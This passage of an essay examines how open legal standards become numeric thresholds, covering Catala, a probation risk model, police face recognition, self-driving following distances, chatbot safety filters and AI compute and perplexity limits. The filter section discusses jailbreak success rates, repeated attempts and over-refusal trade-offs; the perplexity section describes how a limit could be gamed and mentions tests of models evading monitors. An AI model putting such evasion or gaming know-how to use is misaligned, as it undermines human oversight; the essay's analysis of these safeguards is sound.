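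Their formal language builds on Catala, a programming language for statutes, which usually state a general rule and then list exceptions. Suppose the general speed limit is 55, the limit near a school is 25, and an ambulance on an emergency call may go at any safe speed. For an ordinary car near a school, one exception applies and Catala returns 25. For an ambulance on a call near a school, two exceptions apply, so Catala reports a conflict. If the road is private and the general rule doesn't apply, Catala reports a gap. These warnings show people where the text is unclear. Heydari and Leowald note that work with Catala uncovered an error in the software that France used to calculate family benefits.

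But Catala can only report conflicts and gaps in the rules that somebody has written. For the driver with the bleeding passenger, the general rule applies and no listed exception does, so the program returns 55 without any warning. A proof that 55 follows from the coded rules would be correct, but it would not show whether the rules should have another exception.

Structural checks on open-textured arguments have a similar limit. The hawks and doves in the Israeli experiment could each write an opinion that covers every step of the proportionality test, and both opinions would pass even if they disagreed about whether to carry out the killing. Heydari and Leowald also want to use the verifier's result as a reward in training. A model trained on that reward alone would learn to discuss every factor, but it would get the same reward for balancing them foolishly as for balancing them wisely.

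Heydari and Leowald expect the open part of the law to shrink over time. They rely on the philosopher John Horty, who understands precedents as rankings of reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and dangerously fast, and that these reasons outweigh its recreational use. A later court has to ban a motorised scooter that presents the same danger, but has to allow a child's tricycle, which does not. An ambulance brings in a new reason, the emergency, so the court can decide either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

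This describes well how case law makes a standard more definite, but it doesn't show that the open part will eventually disappear. Somebody has to judge whether a slower scooter is still fast enough to present "the same" danger. New inventions and concerns also keep supplying reasons that no court has ranked, as the ambulance does in Heydari and Leowald's own example. The law could become more definite about familiar cases every year while remaining open about new ones.

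Other projects have built systems that divide the work. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) covers Dutch rules that let a trustee undo certain transactions a debtor made before bankruptcy. Its developers worked with an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar to write the overall structure in Catala. The open-textured terms are true-or-false inputs, which language-model components supply by comparing the facts with earlier cases. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) uses a similar design for hate speech, with a fixed decision tree and a language model that judges only the open-textured elements. It reports that the tree made classifications more reliable, which is a separate question from whether a language model can judge such elements well.

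True-or-false inputs suit laws that consist of separate conditions, as many statutes do. They still hide a threshold, because facts that barely satisfy a condition and facts that plainly satisfy it both count as "true". Errors also accumulate. If a case depends on three open terms and a component classifies each correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all three right only 73 percent of the time.

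The design fits less well where a judge must weigh factors together. A driver's speed may be reasonable because excellent visibility makes up for worn tyres. A decision tree that tests separately whether the visibility and the tyres were adequate would classify that driver's speed as unreasonable. The US Supreme Court found this flaw in Florida's checklist for drug-sniffing dogs. The programmers can avoid it by making "was the speed reasonable?" a single input, but then the program contributes almost nothing to the decision.

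Even laws that look definite contain some open terms. Tax law is a standard example of law that suits computers, and Wiles calls tax software the field's clearest success. But Wiles also observes that when tax software produces illegal results, they mostly come from someone manipulating how real events are sorted into accounting categories, and seldom from faulty arithmetic. Deciding whether a week in Hawaii with one meeting was a business expense takes judgement, even if a program can then subtract the expense exactly.

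Whether a word is definite enough for a program therefore depends on the case, and a fixed list of definite and open words can't mark the boundary between code and judgement. "Vehicle" is definite enough when a lorry drives up to the park, but not when a child arrives with an electric toy car. A developer can still use such a list to handle most ordinary cases, as long as people can challenge how the system classified their case, even on terms its designers thought were definite, and somebody has the power to overrule it.

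## Which numbers have AI developers chosen, and what did they do?

Some AI systems already use numbers in place of an open-textured standard, so we can examine who chose each number, why, and what errors followed. A probation department in Philadelphia provides an unusually clear example, because officials had to say how bad each kind of error was before the model could be built.

### How many false alarms is a missed murder worth?

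Probation officers are supposed to watch dangerous people closely and let the rest get on with their lives. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department used to supervise everyone in much the same way, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk*. But the criminologist Lawrence Sherman said in *The Pennsylvania Gazette* that only 1 or 2 percent of the 52,000 people under supervision accounted for the group's high rate of killing and being killed.

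In *Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2009), Richard Berk, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues used more than 60,000 of the department's cases to predict who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. They used a random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees from random samples of past cases and takes a vote among them. They built the model on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

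Such charges are rare, and when Berk tried a conventional statistical model in a related study, it identified none of the people who went on to fail. Berk therefore asked officials how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative, and built the answer into the forest. In the related study, one false negative counted as much as about 20 false positives. By the threshold formula, that means treating people as dangerous once their risk passes 1/21, or just under 5 percent.

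The department's reason appears in a policy digest from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance. Officials thought it worse for somebody to be killed because of a false negative than for somebody to get more supervision and services than they needed. This is a good reason for a ratio above 1, but not for choosing 20 over 10 or 50.

It also leaves out how much supervision helps. A false negative causes a death only if closer supervision would have prevented it. Suppose officials think a killing is 200 times as bad as needless supervision. If close supervision prevents one killing in ten, the ratio should be about 20. If it prevents one in a hundred, the ratio should be about 2, and the threshold rises from 5 percent to 33 percent, even though the officials' moral view is the same.

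Officials can also misunderstand the ratio they are choosing. In his published results, Berk usually treats it as a target for error counts, so analysts adjust the forest until it makes about 20 false positives for each false negative. The threshold formula instead uses how much worse one error is than the other. The two ratios can differ, as they did for Blackstone's ratio.

The ratio also affects arguments about fairness. Suppose critics want to remove a predictor, such as a person's neighbourhood, because it is closely tied to race. If 200 people go on to fail, and removing the predictor raises the share of them that the model misses from 20 to 25 percent, it misses ten more people. At a ratio of 20 to 1, those ten misses count as much as 200 people supervised needlessly, so officials who chose a high ratio have also made it harder to justify removing the predictor.

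The version the department adopted sorted each new probationer into high, moderate or low risk. Three categories allow six kinds of error, so one ratio is no longer enough. The National Institute of Justice reported that the department had used the system successfully for more than four years, and advised other places to decide on an acceptable error rate before building their own. In 2020 *The New York Times* reported on people in Philadelphia whose supervision depended on one of Berk's algorithms. Police in Durham, England, tuned a similar random forest to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, but later stopped using it.

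One merit of Berk's method is that somebody accountable had to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and critics can dispute a ratio of 20. But the people under supervision had no say in it. The model also predicts charges, which are a proxy for violence. If police charge people more readily in some neighbourhoods, the model will overestimate how dangerous those neighbourhoods are.

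### A threshold that British police raised and then lowered

British police can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more suspects but also returns more photographs of innocent people.

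Police want leads, but like other public bodies in Britain, they also have a legal duty to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, which is an open standard. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its live face recognition was biased. Home Office minister Jones said in a parliamentary answer (*Police*, 2025) that the government had commissioned tests of the database's algorithm so that forces could satisfy themselves that they were meeting the duty.

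The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm at the police's operational setting. It returned the right person in more than 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Error rates for people not in the database varied far more by race. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports false positive rates of 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. In 10,000 searches for people in each group who are not in the database, those rates would produce 4 false matches for white people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people.

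A single threshold can have such different effects because the scores don't mean the same thing for every group. Suppose two different white people rarely score above 0.6 when compared, while two different Black women quite often score 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would then exclude nearly all false matches for the white people but let through many for the Black women. A threshold of 0.95 might exclude nearly all of them for both groups, but it would also reject some true matches. The NPL found a milder version of this in the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* quotes NPL scientist Tony Mansfield as saying that bias against Black people appeared at "low and easy thresholds", which he believed the police did not use.

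Police chiefs learned of the database's bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

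Those two percentages measure how many leads the police lost, not how many of those leads were correct. Out of every 100 searches, 42 no longer returned a match. If 10 of the 42 had included the right person, going back to the lower threshold makes sense only if the benefit of a correct lead outweighs the harm of about three sets of wrong ones. If only 2 had, the benefit would have to outweigh the harm of 20 sets. The council could have estimated how many included the right person by following up a sample of old matches. The calculation would still count every wrong match equally, although the people wrongly matched were disproportionately Black, Asian or female.

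The government's main answer to the bias is that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every possible match, according to another ministerial answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. This is real protection, and police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But the software chooses faces because they look like the suspect, so its mistakes are the ones a human is most likely to repeat. Police may also question somebody without arresting them, and nobody knows how often they have questioned the wrong person.

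The public could not easily dispute the threshold, because the Home Office and the council refused to say what it was. Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO, the data protection regulator, about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

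Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's system, asked whether face recognition becomes useful only if its users accept bias. The forces' complaints suggest that, with the old algorithm, it largely did. A better algorithm can reduce both errors at once, which no change of threshold can do, although someone must still choose its threshold. The Home Office had bought one from Idemia and expected it to be in use in 2026. A spokesperson said that it had no statistically significant bias. The NPL tested that algorithm too, for a new national matching service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

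### How close may a careful car follow?

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase does not specify how much space such a driver leaves behind the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a well-known formula for this distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to make the legal duty of care precise enough for software.

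RSS starts from a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and during that moment it may even be speeding up. It then brakes at some guaranteed rate until it stops. The safe distance is just long enough to avoid a collision:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, ρ the response time and a the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car must brake at b or harder, and B is the hardest the front car can brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

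For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), with a = 2 and B = 8 metres per second squared, a response time of one second and b = 4 give a distance of 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 metres. With a response time of half a second and b = 6, the distance is about 39 metres.

| Response time | Rear car's braking (b) | Safe distance | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 103 m | 3.4 s |
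| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s |

All four distances come from the same definition of safety. British drivers would find the first overcautious and the last too close, since their Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on a dry road. The choice also affects other road users because it changes how many cars a lane can carry. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,000 an hour with gaps of exactly 103 metres and nearly 2,500 with gaps of exactly 39 metres.

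The response time is mostly an engineering fact, since a computer can react faster than a person, but choosing b involves a trade-off. A car with b set at 6 can follow more closely because it must brake hard if the gap becomes too short. Hard braking is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if a distracted human is driving behind. The developer therefore has to decide how much passenger comfort and safety for the car behind to give up for shorter journeys, and the word "careful" doesn't specify how much.

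The 2017 paper left such values for regulators and society to settle. A later engineering standard, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include but does not prescribe numbers for them. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, does set numbers. It uses a model of a "competent and careful human driver" to determine which collisions a system must avoid when another car cuts in. The modeled driver brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity and responds 0.75 seconds after noticing the danger, although a driver who took one second could still be careful in the ordinary sense.

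RSS offers a proof instead of an error rate. No car will hit the one in front if every car keeps the safe distance and responds properly when it becomes too short, and if the assumptions about braking hold. Those assumptions can fail if the car in front runs into a stationary lorry, because it then stops much faster than brakes could stop it. Without the formula's last term, which subtracts the front car's braking distance, the rear car would need 159 metres, 56 more than even the cautious setting provides. On ice, the rear car may be unable to brake at the assumed 4 m/s².

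RSS allows some of these collisions by design. A self-driving car that had to allow for every conceivable event could hardly move in traffic, so the rules are based on what a driver should reasonably expect and assign responsibility accordingly, as negligence law does. But a court can decide after a crash that the driver should have expected a sudden stop, perhaps because smoke was drifting across the road. The car uses its preset values of B and b unless its developers planned for smoke.

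The paper also proposed an overall target of one death per billion hours of driving. It assumed that human driving causes about one death per million hours and suggested that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. The British Act requires only that they be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, who are safer than average but probably not a thousand times safer. The stricter target would lead to avoidable deaths if it delayed cars that were ten times safer than people, even though it sounds more ethical.

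### Filters that block dangerous answers

To refuse dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones, many companies that run chatbots add a classifier, a second model that scores a conversation for risk and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic published unusually full figures for one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The classifier's training examples came from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which permits a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas.

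The researchers' first version of the filter held up well against people who were paid to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests. They then built a milder version and tested it on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. The filter cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. On ordinary traffic, the share of refused requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was small enough to be chance. Running the system took about 24 percent more computing.

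Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous attempts of this kind. The filter would stop about 82 more of them than the chatbot alone. If the increase of 0.38 percentage points is real, it would also refuse about 3,800 more harmless requests. The filter would then be worth having only if one dangerous answer is at least 46 times as bad as one needless refusal. Almost everyone would agree that helping someone make a chemical weapon is far worse than that, but the same filter would not be worth using to block swear words.

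Dangerous attempts may be much rarer than that. If only one request in a million were dangerous, the filter would refuse about 4,600 harmless requests for each dangerous answer it stopped. That might still be worthwhile when the danger is a weapon, but the company would need to know how common such requests are, which the artificial test can't measure.

Anthropic later reduced the refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens every conversation with a check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, much as the city's software passed doubtful files to a social worker. The system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so it made at most 500 mistaken refusals in a million. As with the new police algorithm, a better system improved the tradeoff between false alarms and misses more than moving the threshold could.

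The relevant false negative is a person who eventually gets the recipe. The share of attacks that succeed also doesn't measure this, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps trying.

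Many companies use filters built by others. Google lets developers who use its Gemini models choose how readily to block several categories of content. Google warns in its documentation that the filter measures the probability that content is unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, but the threshold formula requires both. A 5 percent chance of helping with a bomb is a better reason to block an answer than a 60 percent chance of a rude joke, yet a filter based only on probability will block the joke first. Developers can reduce the problem by setting stricter thresholds for more serious categories, though severity still varies within each category.

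OpenAI's moderation tool gives developers a score for each category of harm. OpenAI says in the tool's documentation that it expects to keep updating the underlying model, so developers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them. A firm that tested a threshold of 0.7 last year may now be blocking different messages without having changed anything. An audit of the number alone would miss this change, because the effect of a threshold depends on the model it is used with.

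### Counting computation

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that directly, so the Act uses a proxy and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations).

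Developers often estimate this figure for a language model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold, but no user would notice a sudden difference.

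The threshold has some of the flexibility that the four-fifths rule had. A developer whose model is above it may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it as posing such a risk. The Commission can also change the number without new legislation. Training compute is attractive as a proxy because a company can calculate it before the model exists, but can test what the model can do only afterward. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

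California set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute in its frontier AI law, SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, although it expects this to cover more of its own models.

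According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest may well have used more. Even so, these are serious false negatives for a law meant to catch the most capable systems. The threshold stayed fixed, while each improvement in algorithms let developers build a stronger model without crossing it.

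Lowering the threshold covers more small developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the proposed 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ that leading models use, and would burden the firms that can least afford it (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). McCandlish's disclosure a few days later weakens his first point, since some leading models are evidently much closer to 10²⁵ than Sacks supposed. His second point still stands, because a less efficient company may need 10²⁵ FLOPs to train a mediocre model. Legislators could exempt firms with low revenue, but a small firm with a very capable model might be the one they should worry about most.

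### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring the model instead of the computing that went into it. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and agree on limits they promise not to pass until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the measure and called it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The open-textured standard behind it is that people should keep control, and Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how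 much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. These figures must be losses, although news reports call them perplexities, because a perplexity cannot be below 1. If the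 losses are per token and use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 percent to 45 percent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the figures show progress on one company's material. According to Stanciuc, earlier falls in the loss came with fluent conversation, and later ones with expert-level cybersecurity and new results in mathematics. But nobody predicted which skill would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Anyone who set a limit of, say, 0.75 would therefore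 not know which skills they were forbidding.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied and published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by getting rewards for good results.

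Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much that leaves out. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

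A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three Claude models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. These results are strong evidence against using loss as the only limit. Loss can still be useful, because a model with a much lower loss will probably be more capable after the same later training.

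Kaplan's second objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, because it is harder to keep a model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions when training rewards results. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

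The remaining objection is that companies could manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a company trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the test text a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would catch that at once but might miss a subtler version. If a company changes how it divides text into tokens, or trains the model to predict several tokens at a time, it may be hard to tell whether it is cheating or doing ordinary research.

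Comparing companies is difficult for the same reason. Each measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily put together a shared test set. On balance they support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think AI is advancing too fast and even a flawed limit would slow it down. They would prefer that it also restrict work on improving algorithms. Their position makes sense if companies treat a perplexity limit as a first step, but it is weaker if companies adopt the limit and then cite it to resist anything stricter.

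Kaplan would rather use three measures, according to Faisal: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. OpenAI's leaders say a limit should depend on whether people can still monitor the models, and the evasion tests come closest to measuring that. If a model did badly on one measure and well on the other two, the companies would have to decide whether each measure has its own limit or whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. The second option would require them to set relative weights for the measures.

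## What is lost when the standard becomes a number, and can it be recovered?

The disputes over computing thresholds and perplexity are mostly about finding a better number. Some critics think that even the best number loses something the standard had. They have several losses in mind, which need different remedies, and a single example helps to tell them apart. The city that wanted to visit any household where there was "reasonable cause for concern" about a child now visits every family whose probability of needing help is above 0.10, because it treats a missed child as nine times as bad as a needless visit.

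### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose measles breaks out and doctors tell parents to keep their children at home. The city's software treats absence from school as a sign of neglect, so some careful families' scores rise from 0.06 to 0.13 and they get a visit. A few months later, a new national law requires the city to share its visit records with immigration officials. A needless visit can now get a family deported, but the matrix still assigns it a loss of 1. These are the two difficulties Hart described. The developers did not foresee the outbreak, and they had never decided how bad a visit would be if it could lead to deportation. A social worker using the original standard could take account of either as soon as it arose.

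With deferral, a social worker would read the files of the families scored at 0.13 and might well spot both problems. But if frightened families stop going to clinics, they leave fewer records, and the software may score their thin files as low risk. Their scores then fall to 0.02, and nobody reads files with scores that low.

The city can also review its numbers on fixed dates. Suppose a fault causes 50 needless visits a month. With yearly reviews, a fault that starts at a random time will last six months on average and cause 300 needless visits, compared with 75 under quarterly reviews. The council could also make the threshold expire unless it votes to renew it, so that people who want to keep the number have to argue for it. Congress took 15 years to change the 100-to-1 cocaine ratio after its own commission first called it unjustified, and an expiry date would have forced a vote much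 sooner.

A review comes too late for the first families affected. A social worker can sometimes get even the first case right, but one with forty files to read may also miss the connection between the absences and the measles.

### Reasons that a family can answer

A family that scores 0.12 and asks why the city came can learn only that its score is above the 0.10 threshold. Under the old standard, a social worker would have had to give a reason, such as six missed clinic appointments, and the parents could have replied that the clinic had their old address. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) draw this contrast between law and machine learning in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*. Legal rules and standards come with justifications and a long record of how courts have applied them. With a learned model, people can often see all of the inputs and outputs without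 understanding how one led to the other.

The city can recover part of this by publishing its reasons for choosing the number 9, including the alternatives it considered and their likely effects. This would explain the 0.10 threshold, probably better than most social workers could explain their own cutoffs. Because those reasons would not explain why this family scored 0.12, the city could also use a simpler model that adds points for a short list of facts, and send the family the list. The simpler model might predict less well, but the parents could correct errors in the list, such as a wrong address.

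Suppose, though, that the records are right. The model counts missed appointments because they often accompanied neglect in past families. These parents missed theirs because they work nights, and they took the child to another doctor. Their explanation is good even if the model's statistics are accurate, but the model cannot account for it unless somebody has recorded the visits to the other doctor.

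Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, describes a study that shows the difference between predicting a decision and justifying it. The researchers used frequent words and phrases in the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict the outcomes of its cases, with an average accuracy of 79 percent. No lawyer could offer the frequency of a phrase as a reason to rule either way. Lucy concludes that using algorithms to judge cases would replace adjudication rather than improve it.

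Lucy writes about hard cases in appeal courts, where giving reasons is a large part of the job. A decision to knock on a family's door is more like a doctor's decision to order a test, and a 12 percent chance of serious illness is a good reason to order one. The objection becomes much stronger if the city also uses the score to decide whether to take a child into care, because parents could then reasonably demand reasons about their own child.

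The best remedy is a right to have a person decide afresh whether the case meets the standard of "reasonable cause for concern". This takes staff time, and most families would learn of their score only when someone first visited them, so the review could prevent a second visit but not the first.

### One exchange rate for different values

For a family with a 15 percent chance of needing help, the city's matrix assigns an expected loss of 0.85 to visiting and 1.35 to not visiting, so the software sends someone. Yet a thoughtful person might find neither choice better, and might still think so if the chance were 16 percent. The two choices would then be on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense. In a Cherwell interview (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she argues that "forcing a ranking is itself a kind of value distortion", and that AI systems acting on such rankings at scale will be misaligned with human values.

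Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a system that maximises a weighted sum cannot avoid this. Some developers instead use Pareto methods, which discard an option only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, but these leave far too much undecided. Suppose a new policy would find fifty more neglected children but lead to one more needless visit. Because that visit makes the policy slightly worse on privacy, a Pareto method would not rank it above the old one, although almost nobody would find the choice hard.

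Wang's own proposal is to give the system several sets of weights, covering all the trade-offs that are permissible, and let it prefer an option only when every set agrees. It draws on the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person in two minds to a jury whose members each hold a permissible view. Suppose the city decides that a missed child could reasonably count as anything from 4 to 19 times as bad as a needless visit. Those ratios give thresholds of 0.20 and 0.05:

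| Score | Families | At a ratio of 4 | At a ratio of 19 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | No visit | No visit | No visit |
| 0.15 | 200 | No visit | Visit | Hard choice |
| 0.40 | 80 | Visit | Visit | Visit |
| 0.80 | 20 | Visit | Visit | Visit |

The city can therefore settle 800 of the 1,000 cases without deciding on an exact ratio. The method also applies each set of weights to both options. This avoids a fault in the approach that gave each option its own range of values, which failed to rank a career with a raise above the same career without one. If a visit from a nurse the family knows protects the child as well as a visit from a stranger, and upsets the parents less, the nurse's visit will rank higher under every set of weights that gives privacy any importance.

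This is an improvement on the single number 9, though Wang has described the method without building it. A range is easier to defend than a point inside it, but the city still has to defend 4 and 19, and a family at 0.21 gets a visit while a family at 0.20 becomes a hard choice. Somebody also has to decide about the 200 families, and until then they go without a visit, just as they would if the city had decided against one. Wang accepts that handing hard choices to people doesn't work for a self-driving car in traffic, but the city usually has a few days to make them.

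The right range would be difficult to learn from social workers' past decisions. If they visited half of the families at 0.15, they may have disagreed with one another, or each may have been unable to decide and picked arbitrarily. Wang points out that records of choices look the same in either case, and that surveys would help only if respondents could tell an incomparable pair from an equal one, which takes some philosophical training.

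Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that once the software has found a hard choice, people may toss a coin if they are uncertain or the options cannot be compared, but not if the options are on a par. Wang thinks it depends on what is at stake. A coin is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but seems wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Wang's view is more convincing, and the city's cases are closer to the student's.

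Chang thinks people should commit themselves to one option, as Ríos Carrillo thinks judges should. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's project to build this into software. A hiring system would flag candidates who are on a par, the hiring committee would decide which values matter most for the job, and its decision would also shape how the algorithm works afterwards. Wang complains that Chang's earlier writing contained no constructive proposal. The project is an attempt at one, though it is a one-year effort with simplified models.

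Commitment makes sense for somebody choosing a career, because the person who commits also lives with the result. But when a city commits itself to child safety, other people get the visits. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) revises Chang's idea for this reason. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that where many people have a stake in a system, hard choices about its design are political, and no mathematical method can settle them. They also say developers should give the people affected a way to object at every stage, from choosing the problem the system should solve to running it, and should remain willing not to build it.

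In the city, parents might point out that the model includes missed appointments but not the three buses it takes to reach the clinic. Dobbe and colleagues also ask whether people can leave a system (exit) or change it by speaking up (voice). A family cannot opt out of an investigation for neglect, so it has only voice. But the framework is more useful for identifying whom to ask than for resolving their disagreements. If a parents' group says that a missed child is twice as bad as a needless visit, and a children's charity says thirty times, the city still has to choose a ratio or a range.

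### Who gets to choose

With an open standard, many people share the choice of what it means. Shiffrin argues that a legislature that enacts a standard hands some authority back to citizens, who write "the first draft" of its meaning in their dealings with one another, before any court rules on it. "Reasonable cause for concern" once left part of that decision to every teacher, nurse and social worker in the city. When a developer replaces the phrase with a number, such as 9, one person at a software company decides for all of them.

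The usual legal remedy is delegated rule-making. The council would keep the standard and set some limits, and a public agency would propose a number, publish its evidence, answer objections and defend the result in court if necessary. Analysts can make this easier by showing what each option would do. Wang describes a study of donated livers by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of ways to allocate them between American patients. They recorded deaths, differences between regions and the distance each liver travelled, identified the policies that were worse than another all round, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. For the city, a similar exercise gives four options:

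| Lowest score that gets a visit | Visits | Needless visits | Families missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 52 | 44 |
| 0.15 | 300 | 222 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 908 | 0 |

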